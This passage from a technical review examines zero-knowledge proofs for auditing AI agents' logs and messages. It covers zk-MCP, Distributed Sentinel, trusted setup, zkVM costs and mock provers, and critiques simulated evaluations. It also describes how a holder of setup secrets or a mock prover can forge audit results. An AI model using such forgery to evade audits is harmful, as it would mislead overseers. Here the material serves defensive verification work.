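Jing and Qi report an overhead of less than 4.14 percent for their system, but they define the figure inconsistently. In the introduction, they describe it as the overhead of verification relative to total communication. At the start of the evaluation, they describe it as the overhead of generating proofs. Later, they describe it as both the slowdown of the original communication and the share of total time spent on verification. In the conclusion, they call it the total overhead.

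These statements can't all be right. If verification alone takes 4.14 percent of the time, proving and verifying together must take more, and proving is normally the slower of the two. The statement about verification's share is the most specific, so the figure is probably for verification alone. The percentage also depends on how long the language model takes to respond, but the paper reports the same bound for DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gives no times in seconds from which to recalculate it.

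The claim that messages aren't delayed is more convincing, because the agent starts proving only after the session has ended. The proofs still require computation, though, and an agent with many short sessions could build up a backlog of them.

The Proof Gateway can block an order that comes without a valid proof, but zk-MCP produces its proof after the messages have had their effect, too late to block them. The auditor also first sees the hashes when the proof is produced, so the agent could have altered its stored messages before then. The protocol clears the agent's message buffer when the session closes, so nobody can later prove a second rule about the same session unless the operator keeps a separate log.

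### A yes or no from another department

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a problem between departments. In its main example, a research agent writes a note about a bug it fixed in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent receives the note and puts the news in an email to customers. It doesn't know the project is secret, because only the research department's records contain that fact.

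Distributed Sentinel gives each agent a companion program that intercepts its messages. The research department's program attaches a signed label to the note. Before the email goes out, the marketing department's program queries the research department's program about whether information about Titan may go to outsiders. The answer is "False", so the email is blocked, and the marketing department doesn't learn why.

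The marketing department has to trust this answer, but the research department's program can optionally add a proof that it computed the answer correctly from its private records. Wu and Gong use Groth16, a 2016 proof system whose proofs are very short whatever the size of the circuit. They report that generating the 192-byte proof takes 45.2 milliseconds and verifying it takes 2.1 milliseconds, after a one-time setup of 3.2 seconds. An answer without a proof takes about 2 milliseconds.

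Wu and Gong don't say which rule they tested or how large the circuit was, so it is hard to know what these figures apply to. They promise to release the code on publication. Their main result, that the system caught 96 percent of 160 planted violations, concerns the labels and the ordinary yes-or-no queries, so it isn't evidence about the proofs.

A more serious problem is that the proof, as defined, shows only that some set of records exists for which the rule gives the claimed answer. It doesn't include a commitment to the department's actual records, so a dishonest program could invent records in which Titan is unrestricted and prove the answer "True". To prevent this, the department would need to commit to its records in advance, and the proof would need to refer to that commitment.

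Wu and Gong recommend the proofs for cases in which revealing even a yes or no is unacceptable, although the recipient still learns the answer, as their own privacy theorem states. A reply without a proof hides the records equally well, but a proof also gives the recipient a reason to believe the answer.

### Trusted setup

zk-MCP and Distributed Sentinel both depend on a trusted setup, a preparatory step that generates the public values used for proving and verifying. The danger can be shown with the polynomial check from the last section, in which the prover must show that F(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n)·Q(x) at a random point. Systems like Groth16 choose this point during the setup. Call it τ. The setup publishes τ only in a disguised form, which lets provers calculate with it without learning it.

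Anyone who knows τ can cheat. Suppose a log has three payments, so F should be zero at 1, 2 and 3, but the payments break the rule and F(x) = x. Suppose also that τ is 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 23. Then F(5) is 5, and (5 − 1)(5 − 2)(5 − 3) is 24, which equals 1 modulo 23. A cheating prover can submit the constant Q = 5, and the equation F(x) = Q(x)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) holds at x = 5, the only point that is checked. Groth16 uses more complicated equations but has the same weakness.

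*Distributed Security* (2026) calls such secrets "toxic waste", a common nickname, and mentions setup ceremonies with several participants. In a typical ceremony, each participant contributes a secret random number and then destroys it. Nobody can reconstruct τ unless every participant kept their number or colluded. For an audit, the operator and the customer could each contribute. The customer would then know that the operator can't forge proofs, because the customer destroyed its own number.

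Jing and Qi have agents and auditors get the public values from an unspecified "trusted authority", and Wu and Gong say how long the setup takes but not who runs it. If the department that answers the questions also ran the setup, it could keep the secret and use it to produce valid proofs of false answers.

Bulletproofs avoid the problem because their public group elements come from a hash function. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) describes how this works for the curve y² = x³ + 7. A program hashes a public text with a counter to get x, and repeats this with a higher counter until x³ + 7 has a square root y, which makes (x, y) a point on the curve. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns a secret relation between the points. However, according to Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* page, these proofs take longer to verify than SNARKs, the family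 of short proofs that includes Groth16.

### When the rule changes

Groth16's setup combines the secret values with the equations of one circuit, so a circuit with different equations needs a new setup. If Jing and Qi wanted to add a ninth message type, allow 128-byte messages or process sixteen messages at once, they would have to change the circuit, repeat the setup, and send new keys to every agent and auditor. Some systems, such as PLONK, can reuse one setup for all circuits up to a certain size, but each new circuit still needs its own keys, and somebody has to check that its equations express the rule.

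A careful designer can make some changes easy. The customer can lower the $500 limit to $400 without changing the circuit if the limit is a public input, but not if it is written into the equations. A list of approved hosts can also change without a new circuit if the circuit refers to the root of a Merkle tree rather than to the hosts themselves. A new kind of condition, such as a rule that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it, always needs new equations.

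In the Proof Gateway, the governance team changes a limit by signing a new version of the rule, without changing the proving software. This works only for rules the software already supports. Gopalakrishna measured only numeric limits, and names list membership and combinations of rules as the next to benchmark.

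## Proofs of an audit program: zkVMs and their cost

A fixed circuit needs new equations for every new kind of rule. A zkVM's circuit describes a processor instead, so it can prove the execution of any program written for that processor, as *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains. The customer's auditors can write the payment limit, the approval rule and the host rule as an ordinary program, usually in Rust, and update it later without changing the circuit. But proving a program takes far more computation than running it.

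Three well-known zkVMs are SP1, from the company Succinct; RISC Zero; and Jolt, from the investment firm a16z. All three emulate a processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for machine instructions.

### From source code to proof

For the purchasing agent's log, there are five steps:

1. The auditors compile their program into RISC-V machine code. The zkVM's software computes a short commitment to this code, which serves as the program's identity.
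2. The operator runs the code on the 10,000 entries and their salts. The program hashes the entries, builds the Merkle tree, finds the amount in each payment and compares it with $500. It then writes the log root, the limit and the answer to a public output.
3. The zkVM records every machine step in a table, the execution trace.
4. The prover shows that each step follows from the last under the processor's rules.
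5. The prover compresses the result into a short proof.

Suppose the program adds a payment of $312.40 to a running total of $87.60 and then checks the limit. In simplified form, the trace contains these rows:

| Row | Instruction | First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load the amount | – | – | 31,240 |
| 2 | add it to the total | 8,760 | 31,240 | 40,000 |
| 3 | is the amount below 50,001? | 31,240 | 50,001 | 1 (yes) |

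For an addition, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs modulo 2³², according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). A prover that enters 30,000 as the result in row 2 breaks this equation. Other equations ensure that row 2 uses the amount loaded in row 1 and that the processor goes on to the right instruction. The proof covers what the processor does, including this wraparound at 2³². If the audit program stores the total in cents as a 32-bit number, the total starts again from zero at about $42.9 million, and the zkVM produces a valid proof of the wrong total.

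Real zkVMs spread the trace over several tables. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one table for the processor's steps and others for arithmetic, memory and program code. If the processor's table passes an addition to the arithmetic table, both must contain the same numbers. The zkVM checks this with a random test similar to the product test for comparing two logs. It turns each exchanged value a into 1/(γ + a) for a random γ, adds up the results for each table and compares the sums. With γ = 1, the values 3 and 5 give 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 in either order, while 4 and 4 give 2/5.

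The prover then turns the columns into polynomials and checks them at random points, as for any other rule. SP1 and RISC Zero use STARKs, a family of proofs that rely on hash functions and need no trusted setup. A long run produces a very large trace, so SP1 splits it into shards of about 2²² (4.2 million) instructions, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), which used SP1 to prove facts about a secret quantum circuit. SP1 proves each shard separately, then combines the proofs by recursion. It generates a new proof that it has checked the shard proofs, and this proof replaces them.

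Despite the name, a zkVM does not necessarily hide its private input. Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prezta* that people in the field use the term for any system that produces short proofs of a program's execution. SP1's STARK proofs are not zero-knowledge on their own, which is why the quantum project wrapped its final STARK in a Groth16 proof. An operator that sends a customer an unwrapped SP1 proof therefore has no guarantee that the log stays hidden. Wrapping brings back the trusted setup, but the wrapped circuit only checks STARK proofs, so a new audit program doesn't need a new setup.

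### What the customer checks

The customer receives the proof, the program's identity, the log root, the limit and the answer. The zkVM's verifier confirms that a program with this identity produced this output. The customer still has to check that the root is the witnessed one and that the identity belongs to the right program.

The customer can check the identity by compiling the source code and comparing the result. Wei and colleagues compiled a program and computed its identity for RISC Zero in 1.73 seconds. But the customer must use the same compiler. A project's SP1 version normally determines its compiler, so upgrading SP1 can change the identity even if the source code stays the same.

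The auditors also have to be careful about what the program writes to its public output. Prezta lets a technician prove to a device, such as a relay in an electrical substation, that a policy allows a request. Its sample program publishes the request's attributes because the device has to check them. An audit program that did the same with log entries would reveal the log.

Finally, the program can't read a clock. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroOS*, explain that current zkVMs require programs to be deterministic, so the time and any random numbers must be explicit inputs accounted for in the statement being proved. If a rule gives the agent 24 hours to obtain a receipt, the reporting date should be a public input. Otherwise, the operator could pick a date before the deadline expired.

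### Estimating the cycles

The prover's work grows with the length of the trace, which developers measure in cycles, roughly one per machine instruction. A zkVM can run a program without proving it and report the exact cycle count, according to *vApps* (2025), which describes a framework for provable blockchain applications. The operator should get this count before buying or renting hardware. Until then, published measurements allow a rough estimate.

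Hashing the log and its tree means processing about 190,000 SHA-256 blocks. Each of a block's 64 rounds takes about 40 RISC-V instructions, and preparing each block's data takes about 1,200 more. A plain program therefore needs about 4,000 cycles per block, or 760 million in total.

Precompiles, special instructions that send a common operation to a circuit designed for it, reduce this. SP1 has them for SHA-256 and RSA signatures, according to *zk-X509* (2026). *vApps* found that an average call to SHA-256 took 1,188 cycles in SP1, in a sample of 600 batches of Ethereum transactions where the length of the hashed data varied. Hashing the log would take 24 million cycles if this figure applies to each of its 20,000 hashes, or 226 million if it applies to each of the 190,000 blocks. The entries are long, so the true number probably lies in between.

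For one access policy, Wei and colleagues counted 68,598 cycles for checking an RSA signature, 71,429 for matching a text pattern and 13,508 for everything else. The last figure presumably includes parsing the technician's login token, a short text with about nine fields. If parsing a log entry also takes 13,508 cycles, parsing a log of 10,000 entries takes about 135 million. A 1,024-byte entry is perhaps three times as long as the token, which would raise the total to about 400 million.

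Checking the rule means comparing a sum with $500, which takes a handful of instructions. Even at 100 cycles per entry, checking the whole log takes only a million cycles.

These figures add up to between 160 and 630 million cycles, and parsing probably accounts for more of them than hashing. If each entry also contained an RSA signature from the bank, the program would need almost 690 million more cycles, even with RISC Zero's special instructions.

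### Time, memory and money

The speeds in the table come from two sources. Wei and colleagues ran RISC Zero 3.0.3 on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and no graphics card. Their longest run covered 10.5 million program cycles in 1,302 seconds, about 8,000 cycles per second. *vApps* timed SP1 on a batch of Ethereum transactions with 278 million cycles, first on a processor and then on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The last column assumes that either kind of machine rents for $1 an hour, and its figures change in proportion to the actual price.

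| System and hardware | Cycles per second | Time for the log | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, processor | 8,000 | 5.5 to 22 hours | $5.50 to $22 |
| SP1, processor, uncompressed | 105,000 | 25 to 100 minutes | $0.42 to $1.67 |
| SP1, graphics card, uncompressed | 3.1 million | 0.9 to 3.4 minutes | 1 to 6 cents |
| SP1, graphics card, compressed | 1.9 million | 1.4 to 5.5 minutes | 2 to 9 cents |

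A monthly audit would thus run overnight on an ordinary server or in minutes on a good graphics card. The SP1 times don't include the Groth16 wrapping that hides the log.

I would not use the table to choose between the two systems. They ran different programs on different machines, and they count cycles slightly differently. The SP1 figures date from early 2025, and SP1 has since reached version 6 and moved from 32-bit to 64-bit instructions. Jolt would need a separate test.

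Ethereum's workload is also very different from an audit program's. In the two larger batches that *vApps* analysed, between 51 and 63 percent of the cycles went to executing transactions, some of them with heavy elliptic-curve arithmetic. An audit program uses nearly all its cycles for parsing and hashing. Because special instructions are processed in separate tables, two programs with the same cycle count can take quite different times to prove. The estimate for the log could therefore easily be several times too high or too low.

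Measurements from another field also show that proving is slow. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) used RISC Zero to prove that a compiler had run correctly on small C programs. On a machine with two older graphics cards, the median proof took 79 seconds, compared with 9 milliseconds for ordinary compilation, a slowdown of about 8,600 times. Cui and colleagues cite slowdowns of hundreds of thousands to millions of times. The estimate for RISC Zero on a processor is in that range, since an ordinary processor executes roughly three billion instructions per second, about 375,000 times as many as RISC Zero is estimated to prove.

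Memory requirements are moderate. Succinct's *Hardware Requirements* recommends at least 16 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory for proving locally, and warns that some steps fail without enough memory. Succinct's *Hardware Acceleration* recommends at least 24 gigabytes of video memory for graphics cards.

The uncompressed proof for the Ethereum batch of 278 million cycles was 346 megabytes, so one for the purchasing agent's log would probably be 200 to 800 megabytes. Compression reduced the Ethereum proof to 1.5 megabytes. Wei and colleagues say that a Groth16 wrapper can reduce a RISC Zero proof to 256 bytes. Their unwrapped proofs were about 250 kilobytes and took around 15 milliseconds to verify.

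### Reducing the work

Proving time depends heavily on how the program is written. Wei and colleagues' slowest policy took 1,302 seconds to prove without optimization. Using special instructions for the signature check reduced the program from 10.5 million cycles to 805,000, and the time to 176 seconds. The researchers then converted the policy's text patterns into tables of states before compiling, so the zkVM no longer had to build the tables. This reduced the program to 154,000 cycles and the time to 27 seconds.

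Small programs also have a fixed overhead. RISC Zero adds about 29,000 cycles of its own and rounds the total up to a power of two. An empty program took 3.8 seconds to prove. Policies that needed just under 131,072 (2^17) cycles took about 14 seconds, while those that needed slightly more took 28.

For the purchasing agent, a better log format would probably save the most cycles. If the format puts the amount at a fixed position in each entry, the program can read it without parsing the rest. The whole proof would then take between 26 and 230 million cycles. The operator has to adopt this format before it logs the entries, because reformatting them later would change the root.

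The auditors should also compile their rules instead of running them through an interpreter, a program that reads and executes other programs. In *vApps*, a simple calculation on SP1 took 20 to 32 times as many cycles through an interpreter for WebAssembly, a portable program format, as it did when compiled, and 145 to 197 times as many through an interpreter for Ethereum programs. Wei and colleagues avoided this overhead by translating their access policies into Rust, which took about a quarter of a second per policy. Switching to the proof-friendly hash Poseidon helps only if the zkVM has a special instruction for it, because otherwise the program has to compute the hash with ordinary instructions.

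If the customer only needs to know that violations are rare, sampling reduces the work further. With 300 random entries, each with its inclusion proof, the program hashes 13,500 blocks instead of 190,000 and parses 3 percent of the log. By the same estimates, this takes 9 to 28 million cycles, or 20 to 60 minutes with RISC Zero on a processor.

Splitting the work saves time but not computation. SP1 would divide the run into roughly 40 to 150 shards, and several graphics cards could prove them at once. The operator could also split the log into, for example, ten batches of 1,000 entries, but then each proof after the first needs information from the one before. If an approval is the last entry of one batch and the payment it covers is the first entry of the next, the second proof must start with an unused approval. The operator has to link each batch's final state to the next batch's starting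 state, ideally with commitments that hide the states from the customer.

### Proving a log as it grows

The operator can prove new entries every hour instead of waiting until the end of the month. With 10,000 entries in 30 days, the agent adds about 14 an hour, which take 220,000 to 880,000 cycles. Even on a CPU, RISC Zero could prove an hour's entries in about half a minute to two minutes. If each hourly proof also verifies the previous one, which takes some extra computation, the last proof of the month covers the whole log. But the operator has to start again from the first entry if the customer asks a new question in December.

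Lin and colleagues built a chain of this kind for an agent's conversation. First, the owner passes a face check, and the system compares the agent's configuration with a record on a blockchain. Then, at each turn, the program does the following:

1. It verifies the previous proof.
2. It checks that the language model's reply came through a genuine encrypted connection to the provider.
3. It carries out the agent's tool call and commits to the agent's new state.

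If the last proof is valid, every earlier proof was valid too, and nobody swapped or skipped a turn. If one turn fails, no later turn can have a proof. Lin and colleagues tested the chain with RISC Zero 1.0 on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Step | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
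| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

Running the program itself took less than 20 milliseconds per step. Lin and colleagues don't separately report how long checking the encrypted connection took, so it is hard to tell how much of a turn's 38 to 40 seconds went to that check.

The measured proof sizes contradict the paper's appendix, which gives a constant size of 150 to 250 kilobytes regardless of the chain's length. Each step added about 250 kilobytes, which suggests that every proof contains all the earlier ones. At that rate, a chain of 10,000 turns would take more than four days to prove and end in a proof of about 2.5 gigabytes. Compressing the proof at every step would prevent this growth, but in the SP1 tests, compression increased the proving time by 64 percent for the larger Ethereum batch and more than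 doubled it for a smaller one.

The face check also doesn't prove that the owner is present. Software outside the zkVM turns the camera image into a list of 128 numbers, and the proof, as defined, shows only that two hidden lists are similar enough, so anyone can get a perfect match by submitting the same list twice. Tying one list to the owner's stored template would help, but a thief who had copied the agent's configuration file could still submit that template in place of a camera image. The chain is therefore better evidence of which program ran, and in what order, than of who was using the agent.

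### Who sees the log when proving is rented

A zero-knowledge proof hides the log from the verifier, but the machine that makes the proof needs every entry and every salt. Succinct recommends its Prover Network, a remote service, for all but trivial programs. Outside operators run the network's machines and bid for proofs. To take part, they need a suitable graphics card and must deposit at least 1,000 of the network's tokens. A company that submits its log as ordinary private input should assume that the winning bidder can read it.

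A dishonest service still can't prove a false statement. Wei and colleagues suggest renting for devices too weak to make their own proofs, and argue that a compromised service would at worst learn which requests people had made. That may be acceptable for a technician's requests to a relay, but the purchasing agent's log is what the operator wants to hide. Wei and colleagues also warn that anyone who holds a login token can use it, so a service that receives one could misuse it. The operator should therefore remove passwords and access keys from entries before committing to them.

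As an alternative, Wei and colleagues mention dividing the work among several servers so that no single server sees the private data. The operator then has to trust the servers not to pool what they receive. The operator could also prove the shards on its own machines and pay a service to do only the final compression. The service would receive shard proofs instead of log entries, but these might still reveal something about the entries because SP1's shard proofs aren't zero-knowledge.

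For a log of this size, the operator probably doesn't need a remote service. If the estimate of a few minutes per month is roughly right, one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough. For larger logs, Succinct offers software for running a private cluster of at least one CPU machine with 40 gigabytes of memory and one machine with such a card. If the operator already keeps its log with a cloud provider, it can rent the card there without showing the log to anyone new.

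## What mock provers and simulations show

Even a few minutes of proving is slow for a programmer who changes an audit program twenty times a day, so proof software usually offers a way to skip the cryptography. Research papers sometimes skip it too. The words "mock" and "simulated" refer to at least four different shortcuts:

- **Fake proof:** the software runs the program, then returns an object in the format of a proof with no cryptographic proof inside.
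- **Equation check:** the software tests whether the private data satisfy a circuit's equations, but produces no proof.
- **Simulated timing:** a program draws proving times from a probability distribution.
- **Stand-in hardware:** ordinary software signs attestations in place of an enclave, like the mock authority in Gopalakrishna's tests.

None of these is the simulator in the definition of zero knowledge. A single system can also combine real and mock parts. Gopalakrishna's, for example, used real range proofs and mock attestations.

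| Shortcut | Correctness | Soundness | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake proof | the program gives this output, if you trust whoever ran it | no evidence | shows what the public output reveals, but not whether a real proof hides the rest | running time, but not proving time |
| Equation check | the test data satisfy the equations as written | finds some missing equations, if the tester supplies false data | no evidence; the checker sees all the private data | size of the circuit, which allows an estimate |
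| Simulated timing | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence | consequences of an assumed proving time |
| Stand-in hardware | the messages and checks fit together | no evidence that an enclave ran the program | no evidence that an enclave protects the data | no evidence about the hardware's share |

### SP1's mock prover

SP1's source code is public, so anyone can see what its mock prover does in version 6.2.2. If the operator runs the mock prover on the purchasing agent's log, it executes the compiled audit program on the 10,000 entries and keeps the public output. The result is genuine up to this point, so if the log contains a $900 payment, the answer is "violated".

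The mock prover then puts this output into an object that resembles a proof. Its contents depend on which of SP1's four types of proof the operator requested:

| Type | In place of the proof | What the mock's verify function checks |
|---|---|---|
| Core (uncompressed) | an empty list | nothing |
| Compressed | a dummy proof with placeholder values | nothing |
| PLONK or Groth16 | an empty string, with one hash for the program's identity and one for the output | whether the two hashes match |

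For PLONK and Groth16, the object has three more public inputs, which the SP1 code always sets to zero. One is the program's exit code, where zero means success.

In the developers' tests, the mock verifier compares hashes and rejects a PLONK or Groth16 object if the tester checks it against a different program's identity, or replaces the public output without updating the hash. But anyone can compute both hashes, so this comparison detects only inconsistencies. With the core and compressed types, it doesn't detect even those. The operator could change "violated" to "satisfied" in the output, and the mock verifier would still accept the object.

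An operator who controls both the proving and the verifying can therefore report any result. `create_mock_proof`, the function that builds the fake proof, is available to every user of the library and accepts any public output, so the operator doesn't have to run the audit program. The operator can pass in the genuine November root, the $500 limit and the answer "satisfied", and the function computes the matching hashes. If the operator also runs the web page that shows the customer the result, it can truthfully state there that SP1's verify function returned no error.

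A customer who runs the real verifier is safe from this, but has to check that it is the real one. Programs can read the choice of prover from the environment variable `SP1_PROVER`. By default, SP1 uses the real prover on the CPU. The value `mock` switches both proving and verifying to the mock. If the customer copies a configuration file that the operator used for testing, the customer's program may accept fake proofs without any change to its code.

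A comment in the source code describes an earlier bug in which the software sent mock proofs to the real verifier even when a developer had chosen mock mode. The verifier failed because it couldn't read one of the hashes. The developers fixed the bug so that mock proofs pass in mock mode.

The mock object contains nothing from the log except the public output, so it hides the entries perfectly. Testing it doesn't show whether a real proof would hide them too. An operator that tested privacy only with the mock could later send out an unwrapped SP1 proof, which might leak information about the log.

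Some mocks do even less. Base, a blockchain that uses SP1, has a proving service that can use a self-hosted cluster, Succinct's network or, for local tests, a mock. The mock returns fake receipts without collecting the private inputs, so tests with it can't show that the program gives the right answer for those inputs.

### RISC Zero's development mode

RISC Zero calls its proofs receipts. According to its *dev-mode* page, a developer can set the variable `RISC0_DEV_MODE` to run a program without generating a proof. The software then produces a fake receipt with the program's real public output. Only a verifier that is also in development mode accepts this receipt.

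A real receipt has a "seal", which is the cryptographic proof. In the RISC Zero source code, a fake receipt's seal is zero bytes long, so the receipt contains only a claim that a certain program produced a certain output. In development mode, the main verify function still compares this claim with the program and output that the customer expects, so it would detect a later change from "violated" to "satisfied" in the output alone. But whoever makes the fake also writes the claim, and can write "satisfied" in both the claim and the output.

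For production use, developers can compile RISC Zero software with a flag called `disable-dev-mode`, which makes it impossible to fake proving or verifying. If somebody then sets `RISC0_DEV_MODE` to true, the program stops with an error. The flag is off by default, and software compiled without it will accept fake proofs if somebody sets that variable by mistake.

Checking the variable isn't enough to rule out development mode, because a program can now turn the mode on from within its own code. The function `is_dev_mode` doesn't detect this, so the current RISC Zero source marks it as deprecated. RISC Zero's *Security Model* gives outdated advice when it suggests that programs call the function and print a warning if it returns true.

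A customer can't see whether the operator compiled its prover with `disable-dev-mode`, but doesn't need to if its own verifier was compiled with that flag.

### Halo2's MockProver

Halo2, a library for writing circuits, includes MockProver, which works differently from the mocks in SP1 and RISC Zero. It takes the private data, fills in the circuit's table of values, and checks every equation on every row. It doesn't return a proof or anything that looks like one, so there is nothing to send to a customer. Customers could run MockProver themselves only if they had the whole log, in which case they wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

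The documentation gives an example with a deliberate mistake. The circuit should check that a·b − c = 0, but the programmer has written a·b + c. With a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8, the result is 16 instead of 0. MockProver reports the name of the equation, the row and the three values. The real prover might return a proof that fails verification, and the programmer would learn only that something was wrong.

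Other circuit libraries have similar tools. For circuits written with Consensys' gnark library, the company's *Debug and test circuits* recommends a test engine that executes the circuit without running a prover. The company Axiom provides a helper function for MockProver, which checks the equations with ordinary program logic, according to Axiom's *Getting started with Halo2*.

An equation check can detect a wrong equation but not a missing one. A Halo2 circuit typically has one function that defines the equations and another that fills in the values. If the programmer computes a value correctly in the second function but forgets to constrain it in the first, honest test data pass every check. *SoK* (2024), a survey of vulnerabilities in short proofs, documents a missing constraint on an input in a Halo2 circuit from Scroll, a blockchain project. It notes that the same oversight can occur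 in other languages, such as Circom, which Jing and Qi used for zk-MCP.

The approval rule shows how such a mistake can escape testing. Its second equation, pᵢ(1 − sᵢ₋₁) = 0, forbids a payment when there is no unused approval. If the programmer leaves this equation out, MockProver still accepts a log in which every payment has its approval. It also accepts the log "approve, pay, search, pay", in which the second payment has no approval, because all four rows satisfy the first equation, which only updates the state. A programmer who also tests a bad log like this one will notice that MockProver accepts it.

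Even that test misses some omissions. Suppose the circuit contains both equations, but nothing in it ties pᵢ to the text of the entry. The honest software reads "pay" in the fourth entry and sets p₄ to 1, so MockProver reports a violation and the circuit appears to work. But a cheating operator can set p₄ to 0. All the equations then hold, and the real prover will produce a valid proof that every payment had an approval. To find this flaw with MockProver, the tester has to put the false value into the table deliberately.

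*zkFuzz* (2025) defines a circuit as under-constrained if, for some input, it accepts an output that differs from the one the program computes, or if it accepts an input on which the program would abort. Testing one honest run shows that the circuit accepts the right output for that input, but not whether it rejects every wrong one.

*Dev Tooling*, a chapter of a course on Halo2, correctly warns that a successful MockProver run is not a proof, since it involves no commitments and no Fiat–Shamir challenge. But one of its exercises is misleading, because it asks students to run MockProver on an under-constrained circuit and confirm that it reports the faulty row and constraint. MockProver can report a constraint that the data violate or a value that the programmer forgot to fill in, but it can't identify a missing constraint.

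### A simulated proving time

Adapala and Alugubelly's Aegis Protocol, from August 2025, gives the clearest example of a simulated result in the work on agents. The abstract reports a median proving time of 2.79 seconds and a 0 percent success rate across 20,000 attack trials, but no prover ran. Adapala and Alugubelly say they first tried to include real cryptographic libraries, such as the post-quantum library liboqs, but had problems building the software. They then wrote a simulation with up to 1,000 agents and left real proofs with Halo2 to future work.

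The simulation draws each proving time X from a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of X follows a bell curve:

X = e^(μ + σZ), with μ = 1.025 and σ = 0.145,

where Z is a standard normal random number. Half of all draws have Z below zero, so the median of X is e^μ. Since e^1.025 is 2.79, the reported median simply restates the input. The same is true of the reported standard deviation of 0.41 seconds. For a log-normal distribution, it is

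e^(μ + σ²/2) · √(e^(σ²) − 1),

which also comes to 0.41 for these two parameters.

Adapala and Alugubelly say they chose the parameters to match published benchmarks, but don't say which ones or how large the circuits were. Their example rule only compares two clearance levels between 1 and 4. Gopalakrishna's measured range proofs took milliseconds, although with a different proof system, so 2.79 seconds may be far too long for such a small rule, or far too short for one that covers a whole log.

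The paper also tests whether the result is stable. It reports that lowering the latency by 20 percent gave a median of 2.71 seconds and raising it by 20 percent gave 2.88, each only about 3 percent from the original. Making every proof 20 percent faster or slower would have given medians of about 2.23 and 3.34 seconds, so the software must have changed something else. One possibility is that it shifted μ by 20 percent of σ, which would give 2.71 and 2.87, but the paper doesn't describe the calculation. Either way, the small change comes from how the simulation applied the 20 percent, and isn't evidence of how stable the proving time of real software would be.

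The attack results have a similar problem. In 10,000 trials an attacker impersonated another agent, and in another 10,000 it tried to violate a policy. No verifier checked any actual proofs, so the outcome of each trial depended on rules written into the simulation. If false proofs always fail under those rules, the attacker's success rate will be 0 percent regardless of the number of trials.

The simulated attackers also never adapted their approach after a rejection. A real attacker would look for weak points, and the paper describes one, in which an overflow in the circuit grants an agent permissions it shouldn't have. The simulation couldn't have revealed such a flaw because it contained no circuit.

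Adapala and Alugubelly acknowledge most of this, describing their evaluation as simulation-based and early-stage. But they overstate its results when they write that it demonstrated the protocol's effectiveness and established a performance baseline. A simulation can help an operator plan capacity, for example by estimating how long requests would wait if 1,000 agents shared ten provers and each proof took 2.79 seconds. The operator would have to replace the 2.79 seconds with a measured time before relying on the estimate.

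### Telling a mock from a real prover

The most reliable check is for the customer to verify the operator's proof independently. The customer gets the verifying software from its developer, compiles the audit program to get the program's identity, and checks the proof on its own machine. If the real verifier accepts the proof, the operator's settings don't matter, because a fake could pass only if the proof system or its software had a flaw. A reader of a research paper can do the same if the paper is published with a proof and the data needed to verify it.

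The customer can also test the verifier with a deliberately false statement. The customer makes a test log with a $900 payment, calls SP1's `create_mock_proof` with that log's root and the answer "satisfied", and submits the result. A mock verifier accepts it because the hashes match, while a real one rejects it. Changing the answer in a valid proof is a worse test. SP1's mock verifier also rejects altered PLONK and Groth16 objects, and RISC Zero's development mode rejects altered receipts, so a rejection in those cases doesn't show that the verifier is real.

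Testing the circuit as well requires trying to prove a false statement with the real prover. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* describes how to do this for zkVMs. The testing software changes a value in the execution trace and checks whether the nearby equations still hold. If they do, a modified prover generates a complete proof with the false value in it, and the zkVM's unmodified verifier checks the proof. A case counts as a missing constraint only if that verifier accepts.

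Checking a proof's size catches mock proofs submitted by mistake. SP1 returns an empty byte array for a mock Groth16 or PLONK proof, and RISC Zero's fake receipts have an empty seal, while even a real proof in a Groth16 wrapper has 256 bytes. But a dishonest operator can fill a file with random bytes, and only running a verifier can distinguish these from a proof.

Proving time is even weaker evidence that a proof is real. A fake proof takes little longer than running the program. For the purchasing agent's log, that would probably be seconds, while a real proof would take minutes on a graphics card or hours on a CPU. A suspiciously short time is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but a plausible one proves little because RISC Zero lets developers add a simulated delay to the development-mode prover. It helps to check whether a paper's reported times grow with input size and whether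 the paper lists the prover's version and the hardware.

Finally, the customer should look at the build and run settings, above all its own:

- For SP1, `SP1_PROVER` should not be `mock`, and the code should not select the mock directly. The SP1 library also allows a program to do this with a call to `.mock()`, whatever the variable says.
- For RISC Zero, the customer should compile the verifier with `disable-dev-mode`.
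- For a proving service like Base's, the operator should state which mode produced the proof.

The settings an operator reports about its own machines are only as trustworthy as the operator. They are still useful inside a company, where the more likely problem is that somebody forgot to change a test setting.

### What mocks are good for

A mock run of the audit program shows the operator whether the log passes before they start a proof that takes hours to compute. If the log contains an unapproved payment, the program reports "violated". The mock run also shows the exact public output that the customer will receive. If a bug in the program writes a supplier's account number to that output, the operator can find it before sending anything out.

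Mock proofs are also useful for testing the software around the prover. The customer's program should reject a proof for the wrong audit program or an outdated root, and its programmers can check this in automated tests with mock Groth16 proofs. Mock core and compressed proofs are less suitable because SP1's mock verifier accepts them even with the wrong program's identity.

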